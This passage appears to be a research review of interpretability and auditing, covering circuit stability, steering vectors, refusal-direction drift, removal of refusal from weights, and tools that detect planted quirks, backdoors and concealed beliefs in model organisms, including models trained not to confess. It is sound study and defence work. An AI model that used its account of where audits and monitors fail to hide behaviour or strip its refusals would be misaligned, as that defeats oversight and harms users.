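A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task inside a model. The components are usually MLPs and attention heads, which move information between tokens. To test a circuit, researchers keep its activity and replace everything else, for instance with average activity or with activity from a different prompt. If the model still does the task, the circuit is sufficient. *Query Circuits* (2025) also describes the reverse test, which disables the circuit and keeps the rest. If the task then fails, the circuit is necessary. A common score for the first test is

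*faithfulness = performance of the circuit alone / performance of the full model*

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) identified a circuit of 72 attention heads that Llama 7B uses to track which object is in which box, then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
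|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The original model's circuit still worked in all three modified models, but in the two arithmetic models it accounted for less than half of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched those two models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all the heads in the original circuit. The original circuit was still correct for these models, but it left out more than half of the heads involved.

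*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) later tested how bad training data affects a well-studied circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the circuit supplies "Mary". Fine-tuning on correct sentences strengthened the circuit and added heads that did the same jobs. Fine-tuning on sentences that ended with a random name damaged particular heads, especially those that copy the right name to the output. After three passes through the bad data, the model still preferred the right name, but only slightly. A few passes through correct sentences restored the original mechanism. However, the bad examples all targeted this one task, while accidental errors in a public dataset would be spread over many.

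Newer results on larger models are less reassuring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. They mapped the circuits responsible in the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they kept the top 5 per cent of connections, the base and chat circuits in each pair shared about 65 per cent of their connections.

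Despite that overlap, a circuit from one version did not always work in the other. For prompts with a low number, the base Qwen model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.917, but the chat model's circuit reached only 0.291 when applied to the base model. Circuits often transferred well for prompts with a high number. The missing third of the connections can evidently matter more than the shared two thirds, so Owusu and colleagues suggest rechecking any intervention after further training. The location of the changes may be more predictable. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning mostly rewired the middle layers and changed the early ones very little.

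### Circuits after pruning

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and examined the same name-completion circuit.

| Version | Correct name | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| Half the attention heads removed, weakest first | 45.7% | 41.2 |
| 30% of MLP neurons removed, by weight size | 17.7% | 74.6 |
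| 30% of attention heads removed at random | 36.4% | 140.1 |

Removing half the attention heads deleted the circuit's output heads and reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Removing neurons left all 26 heads in place but reversed the effect of the heads that copy names. Those heads attended mostly to the wrong name, so the model was wrong far more often than chance. An auditor who checked only that the heads were still there would have missed this change.

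Faumi and Sumanathilaka blame the loss of the largest neurons, but their stated method removes those with the smallest weights, so the cause remains unclear. They also stress that, judged by perplexity, the reversed model is less damaged than the one with randomly removed heads. But the reversed model's perplexity is still more than six times the original's, which is enough to show that it was damaged. They did not retrain the models after pruning, although people who prune models usually do.

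A circuit's score on the original model also may not reliably show which components compression should spare. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, *CircuitKIT* (2026) used ten methods of finding important components to decide what to prune. Circuits that were more faithful by one common measure tended to produce worse pruned models, with a correlation of −0.78. With quantisation, the same measure had no clear relation to how well the model did.

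### Circuits in other models

A distilled student has its own weights, so an auditor can't locate the teacher's attention heads in it by number. The same kind of information may still matter in both. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models and found circuits for largely the same concepts in each, but the circuits were in different layers and built up differently from layer to layer. Two models are too few to show whether architecture, data or chance caused the differences. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports more overlap between Llama models of 7 and 70 billion parameters than between different families, and more for arithmetic than for questions about language. It first matched features with correlated activations, which may have raised all its overlap figures.

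Researchers can transfer a dictionary between separate models if they first fit a mapping between the models' internal states. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear mapping, plus a constant, between models of different sizes and used it to carry over the dictionary's weights. Training a dictionary for the larger model then takes less compute.

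Any claim that a circuit has changed also needs a check on how much the search results vary between runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for circuits in five Pythia models under five conditions and, for three of the models, reports how often each connection reappeared in three repeat runs. Of the connections found under only one condition, 87 to 89 per cent appeared in only one run, while 60 to 82 per cent of those found under all five conditions appeared in every run. An auditor who searches the original and the fine-tuned copy only once each could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of fine-tuning.

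## Do steering methods work beyond the models they were first tested on?

People use steering to make a model refuse more often, answer more briefly or stay closer to the facts, and auditors use it to expose hidden behaviour. Researchers usually test a new steering method on only a few models, so their results are weak evidence of whether it will work on other models or on modified copies of the tested ones.

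### Building a steering vector

Steering replaces the internal state *h* at one layer with *h + αv*. Researchers usually find *v* the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting the average state on one set of examples from the average on another. The two sets can differ in any behaviour. For example, one can contain honest replies and the other dishonest replies to the same questions. The user has to choose the layer, the strength *α* and the example prompts, and each choice can determine whether steering works.

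The layer matters because a useful vector contains more than the meaning of the words it came from. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) steered GPT-2-XL with the difference between "Anger" and "Calm". Adding the difference between the raw word vectors at layer 20 had much less effect than adding a difference taken just before layer 2, which had less effect than the normal steering vector.

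Steering success also depends on which internal states are used to build the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only those states, and success rates changed substantially in all three models tested. The best states came from the point where a model is about to produce the behaviour. Cao and colleagues found that their probes lost the most separation at a similar point, the last token before the answer, so vectors taken there may most need recomputing after fine-tuning.

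### Contrasting early and late layers

The broadest replication, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by changing the probabilities of the next token. It relies on the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. A language model normally multiplies its final internal state by a table *W* to get a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the state at layer *ℓ*:

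*q_ℓ = softmax(h_ℓ W)*

DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's, and scores each token *x* by how much its probability has grown:

*score(x) = log( q_last(x) / q_early(x) )*

DoLa ignores tokens to which the last layer assigns very low probability. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. The last layer gives Sydney 0.45 and Canberra 0.40, while the early layer gives them 0.30 and 0.05. Sydney's probability has grown by a factor of 1.5 and Canberra's by a factor of eight, so DoLa selects Canberra.

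The DoLa paper reported results only for the Llama 1 family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly with the best settings found for it.

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
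| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The small changes are uncertain. With the slightly different baselines in the paper's appendix, Qwen2 7B's loss becomes a small gain and Llama 3 70B has a small loss. Pythia improved on the first test, but its accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent on a second test, completing news articles. Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both tests.

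Even on Llama 1, part of DoLa's reported gain came from a scoring error. Its developers had reported that DoLa raised a measure of the total weight the model gives to correct answers from 0.41 to 0.64. But they had left out the softmax step, and this omission favoured longer answers. With the step restored, the score was 0.52. Da Silva and colleagues could reach 0.62 without DoLa by adding a constant to every token's score.

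They attribute DoLa's failure to its assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities until the same late layer, where both rose sharply. If the early layer had given Sydney and Canberra probabilities of 0.001 each, Sydney's would have grown 450-fold and Canberra's 400-fold, so DoLa would still have answered Sydney.

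### Vectors that replace examples

The other two methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A model given "hot, cold; tall, short; wet" can predict that the next word is "dry". A task vector is the model's internal state at one layer after it has read such examples. The user substitutes this vector for the state at that layer when the model reads a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to the task, and the user adds it to the state.

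Da Silva and colleagues tested both on eleven tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered more than a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
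| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The "best settings" figures are optimistic because they take the highest score from a large search over settings.

Results varied widely between model families. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all the tasks in GPT-J, an older model that earlier researchers had studied, but failed on many of them in Qwen2 7B. They also worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more. Size didn't help function vectors in the same way, as they worked especially badly in Gemma 2 27B.

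The function vector method assumes that a few attention heads carry a task. This held for GPT-J on the capital cities task, where a vector built from 2 of the model's 448 heads worked almost as well as any. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Both methods also assume that the vector will work in at least one layer. In some models it worked in none, and in the rest the best layer varied widely.

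Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or the type of attention, and found no clear pattern. They suspect differences in training data and methods but couldn't test this. Their tasks measure skill with words and facts, so the results can't show how well steering controls refusal or honesty in the same models.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

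Steering can also be unreliable within a single model. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 training examples each. They measured whether steering made the model favour the answer that showed the behaviour. On average it did, but for about a third of the test questions it had the opposite effect. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

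A steering vector is the average of the differences between two internal states, one difference for each pair of answers in the training examples. Vectors worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. If one pair gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from both. Vectors also worked better when the states with and without the behaviour were well separated along *v*, as measured by the *d′* used for probes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer version of the work, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

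Braun and colleagues found that seven prompt formats produced vectors that steered about equally well, even though the vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. Braun and colleagues used one model and multiple-choice questions, so their result may not hold for longer answers.

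### Side effects

A vector that produces the intended behaviour may also damage the rest of the answer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making answers express a chosen concept, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, fluency, and relevance to the user's instruction. The table shows changes in these scores for the 2B model, in English and on average across four other languages.

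| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Fluency lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

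The simple difference of averages described above made answers express the concept only slightly more, while relevance and fluency each fell by nearly as much. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token, had a much stronger effect but made answers less relevant. On both models, any form of activation steering that expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt also caused more side effects overall.

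The comparison may somewhat understate how well steering works. All the single-layer methods used layer 20, which is about halfway through the 9B model but more than three quarters of the way through the 2B model, and another layer might have worked better. Still, prompting is sensible to try first because a prompt is easy to move to a modified copy of a model.

Steering may have side effects in fine-tuned models that it doesn't have in pretrained ones. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. This suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. The difference didn't show up in overall bias scores. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé warn that few evaluations check for damage to behaviours closely related to the one being steered.

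### Reusing a vector after further training

How well a steering vector built on one model works on a modified copy seems to depend on the behaviour. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with versions their developers had trained further. The direction for truthfulness was very similar in both and still worked in the further-trained versions, but the direction for refusal changed and transferred poorly. Developers teach refusal largely during this later training, so a short fine-tune of a chat model may change the refusal direction less.

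In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning partly transferred between models in the same family. Base models given vectors trained on instruction-tuned or mathematics models gained 28 to 74 per cent as much as they did from vectors trained on them directly. An ordinary user would transfer vectors in the other direction, from a base model to a fine-tuned version of it.

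Asif and Mohammadi Amiri distinguish two ways fine-tuning can make an old refusal vector less useful. The internal states for harmful requests may move away from the refusal direction, or the direction itself may rotate. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the rotation in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 examples from Alpaca, recomputed the refusal direction during training, and compared it with the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first of ten passes through the data. The drift was strong in the layers nearest the output, though in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers.

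To test whether drift causes the loss of safety, they added a penalty to the training. It grows when the part of the internal state along the original refusal direction *r* changes:

*penalty = |r·h now − r·h before training|*

The penalty worked best when it was strong at the start and then removed. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got past the models' refusals, averaged over six tests, four of which used prompts designed to defeat refusal.

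| Model | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Early penalty | Early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

The penalty reduced the drift and the harm, with almost no loss of accuracy on the reasoning task. This supports the idea that drift contributes to the loss of refusal. But the penalty also stops the refusal signal from shrinking, so the experiment can't show which effect matters more.

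Safety patches built from the original model's direction still strengthened refusal in fine-tuned copies, so the old direction can remain useful despite drift. Someone steering a copy should test both the old direction and a newly computed one.

### Steering built into the weights

A developer can also build steering into the weights before release, as the makers of abliterated models do. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive later training. They edited five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, removing refusal in one version and shortening answers in another.

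They then trained all the weights of each edited model further, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction set in which about 0.1 per cent of the answers are refusals. In reinforcement learning, a separate model scored its answers and the training favoured those with high scores. The share of the edit's effect that remained is

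*share kept = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − rate after edit)*

Llama 3.2 3B originally refused 97 per cent of harmful requests, then 8 per cent after the edit and 63 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The share of the edit's effect that remained after fine-tuning is therefore (97 − 63) / (97 − 8), or 38 per cent. When the behaviour being measured is brevity, the formula uses answer length instead of the refusal rate. In the table, a figure above 100 means training strengthened the effect, and a negative figure means the model went past its original behaviour.

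| Model | Refusal removal kept, supervised | Refusal removal kept, reinforcement | Brevity kept, supervised | Brevity kept, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back much of the refusal, even though only about one in a thousand training examples contained a refusal. Brevity survived well in the three Llama models, probably because the training data did little to encourage longer answers. Qwen's low figure for brevity makes the change look larger than it was, since its answers grew by only about ten tokens. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different data, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally undoes less of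 the steering.

Training reversed less than 1 per cent of the edit to the weights in every run, even when refusal had returned completely. The models must have restored refusal by some other route, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Inspecting the weights therefore can't confirm that built-in steering still works, so developers have to test the model's behaviour after each round of training. Glass and colleagues did not test LoRA or quantisation, the changes that ordinary users are most likely to make.

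### Does model quality predict steerability?

The evidence shows that model family and training method matter, but it can't show whether model quality does. In the most controlled comparison, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests. One version of each model learned to imitate safe answers, another also learned to write out its reasoning, and the third learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The training method changed the refusal direction in every family, and the versions that learned to write out their reasoning differed most from the others.

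The damage steering did to general knowledge depended mainly on the model family. At a strength of 10, the three Llama versions scored between 0 and 4 per cent on a set of MMLU questions, compared with 28.5 to 35.5 per cent without steering. The Gemma versions' scores hardly changed, even at higher strengths. Qwen's results depended on which layers were steered. Steering the layers where the refusal direction was largest cut the attack success rate on the imitation-trained version by 28.2 percentage points, but it also made Qwen's general knowledge collapse. Steering the layers with the most influence on refusal cut the attack success rate by only 10.8 points.

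This comparison can't separate the effect of model family from the effect of model quality. The Llama versions were weak before steering, with scores not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the Gemma versions scored between 40 and 55 per cent. The typical size of the internal state also differs between families, so the same steering strength may be a much larger change in one model than in another.

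Steering doesn't always work better on larger models. Larger models did better with task vectors, but McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes resists steering. It returned to the task partway through 3.8 per cent of its answers while the steering was still active, whereas smaller models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

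To isolate the effect of data quality, researchers would have to fine-tune the same original model on clean and on mislabelled data, then build and test vectors on both copies. None of these studies did this. Until somebody does, the best available check is to measure on the fine-tuned copy how well the training examples agree and how well *v* separates them. Braun and colleagues showed that these measurements predict which behaviours respond to steering in one model, but did not show that they predict which models will respond.

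## Do auditing tools that succeed on research models work on models trained in more realistic ways?

An auditor has to find out whether a model has a fault without knowing what the fault might be. To measure how well a tool helps, researchers plant an unusual behaviour, or quirk, in a model organism and count how often an auditor who hasn't been told what it is finds it.

Researchers make most model organisms by briefly training a finished chat model, either on conversations that show a quirk or on invented documents, such as news articles, that describe it. A fault in a deployed model is more likely to come from a small part of a large and varied training set. A tool could therefore do well on model organisms by detecting side effects of the brief training that wouldn't accompany many real faults.

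### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that these side effects are common. They studied 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as cake baking, some gave risky financial advice, and some gave hints about a secret word. The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their internal states at each of the first five tokens:

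*δ = mean of (h in the organism − h in the original)*

*δ* revealed the quirk even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. The researchers turned *δ* into lists of words with the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. At the most informative token position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For one model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added *δ* to the organism's internal state as it wrote, its text resembled its training data.

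An automated auditor based on GPT-5, which received these results and could send five prompts to the models, identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the model organisms. The best auditor without the comparison did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always favouring cake-related text. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's state along *δ* with the same part of the original's state. The organisms became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

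Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten about the quirk made a large difference. With equal amounts, the auditor's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. However, mixing also weakened the false facts themselves, especially in Llama 3.2 1B.

Broad chat training left little or no trace, while adapting a model to a particular field left weaker traces that the researchers could still partly detect. A model that a shop fine-tuned only on its product catalogue may therefore be fairly easy to audit this way, but one trained on a broad mixture of public datasets would probably be harder.

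### Asking questions about internal states

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. In *Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), the oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The user writes a question with one placeholder token for each recorded state *v*. When the oracle reaches a placeholder, the software adds *v* to the oracle's own internal state *h*:

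*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

Here *‖h‖* is the length of *h*. The formula rescales *v* to that length, so that states from different layers have a similar influence.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. It learns to answer questions about instructions given to the examined model, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after the recorded states. Training took 10 hours on a data-centre GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters.

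Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle only on the original model's internal states, then reused it unchanged on fine-tuned copies. In one test, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads internal states. In another test, where models followed hidden coded instructions, the oracle's advantage was smaller, 59 per cent compared with 52.

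Oracles often guess wrongly, and they usually give an answer even when they have little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the prompt from the model's internal states and answer from that text alone, which adds nothing to reading the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the answers could not come from the text. The oracles for open-weight models gave the right fact about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training, so they can read a little of the information that fine-tuning added.

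### The same quirk trained in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much an auditing tool's success depends on how researchers train the model organism. They built 61 model organisms, each with one of three harmless quirks. One group believed false facts about cakes, such as that they should bake at 450°F. Another favoured Italian food, and the third brought up submarines when discussing military subjects. Most of the models came from OLMo 2 1B, whose training data is all public, and the rest from Gemma 3 1B.

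The most realistic of the seven training methods built the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training. OLMo's developer had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues repeated that stage with the original data, about 378,000 pairs, but changed or added a small number of pairs (less than 2.5 per cent) to introduce the quirk.

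The other six methods added the quirk to a finished model. They used DPO, example conversations or invented documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. These runs were much shorter. For the cake quirk in OLMo, training on documents alone took 960 examples.

Quirks that appear more often are easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. The models they kept for the main comparison showed the quirk in 23 to 32 per cent of answers about cakes, 9 to 15 per cent of answers about food, and 72 to 81 per cent of answers on military subjects. On unrelated subjects, it appeared in 0.14 per cent of answers on average.

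They then applied four tools to the difference between each organism and its original. For activation oracles and steering with the average difference, a language model that didn't know the quirk tried to name it from the output. The other two tools were the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences in how layers represent words. For these, a judge that already knew the quirk picked out the relevant words, which is easier than a real auditor's task.

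Every tool's results depended heavily on the training method, even though the quirks were equally strong. Models with the quirk built into normal training had the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in almost every comparison. However, the logit lens revealed the Italian food quirk fairly well in one of these models. The ranking of the other training methods varied with the quirk, the tool and the original model, so none was consistently easy or hard to audit.

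Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracles' success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but they did not hold the strength of the quirk constant, so part of the effect they found may have come from the quirk becoming weaker.

Submarine models trained on entirely generated examples were generally harder to audit than those trained on existing conversations that the researchers had rewritten. Changing just the order of the data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only with the cake quirk, which was hard to detect in most versions.

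### Quirks passed on through distillation

The researchers also used the models as teachers for 96 distilled students. Each student started as a clean model from the other family, so OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers and Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers. They then trained each student on its teacher's answers until it showed the quirk about as often as the teacher did. Some teachers had no quirk training and were instructed to show the quirk instead. The averages below exclude their students.

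| Models | Oracle identified the quirk |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, quirk built into normal DPO | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given the quirk by later DPO | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with the quirk built into normal DPO | 4.8% |

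These figures somewhat overstate how well the oracle would work in a real audit, because the researchers tried it at two layers and kept the better result for each model. An auditor who didn't know the quirk couldn't tell which layer had given the better answer.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data are easy to detect partly because of their unnatural style. A student is instead trained only on its teacher's answers, in which the quirk appears among ordinary text. The team didn't test this explanation directly.

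Many deployed models are also distilled, including the small DeepSeek model that is common on open Ollama servers. If such a model picked up a fault from its teacher, these tools would probably be less likely to find it than the results on standard model organisms suggest. The evidence for this is indirect, because the study's students had about 1 billion parameters and learned a single harmless quirk, whereas DeepSeek's distillation was far broader. Models this small may not be capable of sophisticated deception, so the study can't show how easily the tools would detect such deception.

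### Is a damaged model harder to audit?

Some training methods also damage the model organism. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested whether this damage affects what an auditor can find, using 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues' study. It is the closest evidence on auditing poorly trained models. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and on those that still conversed well (correlation 0.61).

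Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 80 small Gemma models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car. The released versions had lost some of their ability to converse. Wang and colleagues retrained them with DPO, which restored much of it. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities improved most.

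A third set of models gave a less consistent result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. For racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). For gender bias, it revealed less in models that conversed better (−0.40). Careless training may therefore make some faults harder to read from a model's internal states, but the evidence is only correlational, and the pattern doesn't hold for every fault.

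Asking these medical models to reason step by step was often informative. An auditor using only prompts was more likely to identify the bias when more of a model's written reasoning mentioned it, with a correlation of 0.79. This check needs few resources and no access to the weights.

### Comparing a copy with its original

Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing each organism with the model it was made from. The table shows the share of the logit lens's probability on words relevant to the submarine quirk at OLMo's last layer. The first column of figures uses the difference between the organism and the original model, and the second uses the organism alone.

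| Training method | With the original | Organism alone |
|---|---|---|
| Built into normal DPO | 3.4% | below 0.001% |
| Later DPO, mixed data | 9.5% | below 0.001% |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 20.8% | below 0.001% |
| Conversations, mixed data | 16.2% | below 0.001% |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 68.7% | 0.001% |

The low figures for the organism alone are unsurprising, because at the last layer the logit lens shows the model's ordinary predictions for the next word, and in general conversation that word is rarely related to submarines. Subtracting the original model's state removes most of what the two models have in common and leaves the effect of the training.

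An auditor can also compare the weights directly. The method in *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), starts with the change in each table of weights that writes into the internal state:

*ΔW = W in the copy − W in the original*

Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits *ΔW* into separate directions and ranks them by how much they contribute to the change. The method keeps the top 20 directions from each of two tables per layer. While the copy runs, the software measures how closely the copy's internal states line up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values so far. An input that produces a value outside this range triggers an alarm.

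Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors, which drop their safety behaviour when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In nine set-ups, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of answers to prompts with the trigger and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of harmless inputs. It was less consistent on three models trained to forget certain topics, detecting 36 to 95 per cent of questions about those topics.

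The method needs no examples of the fault, but it does need a lot of ordinary use to set its ranges. The chance that the latest of *n* similar inputs sets a new record in one direction is at most 2/*n*, since it could be the highest or the lowest so far. With *t* directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about

*2t / n*

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this formula guarantees a rate below 1 per cent only after about 256,000 ordinary inputs. The actual rate may be much lower, but a small business can't rely on that without checking. In a quantised copy, *ΔW* also includes rounding errors, which could hide a small change.

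*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary texts and compares the scores they give every possible next token, without using internal states or weights. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most in the copy, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. For example, a small rise in the score for "chocolate" across many unrelated texts would show up in the count even if the word remained far too unlikely to appear in any answer.

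This method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every proportion of unrelated training data, and it helped an automated auditor more. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. Reward models score answers during training, and one false belief was that they favour recipes containing chocolate. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. The method's list of words contained clues to about a third of the beliefs. But the researchers already knew all 52, and an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what it meant.

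In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. They tested the adapter on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts, and present it as a proof of concept.

All these comparisons are difficult with an undocumented copy, because its description may name the wrong original or none at all. A merge has several parents, and a student trained from scratch has no original to subtract. A related model can sometimes replace the exact original. When Minder and colleagues compared ten false-fact organisms with the base model instead of the chat model, their auditor did about as well. Those organisms had unusually strong traces, however, so weaker faults might be hidden by the larger differences between a base model and a chat model. Zhong and Raghunathan analysed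 the copy's weights without any original and detected every backdoor in some models, but did little better than chance in others.

### Auditing without the original

The largest test of tools that don't need the original is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Its main models are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. These models are much larger than those in the study of 61 organisms, and some of the behaviours are closer to real safety concerns. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations and half from documents. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess when asked.

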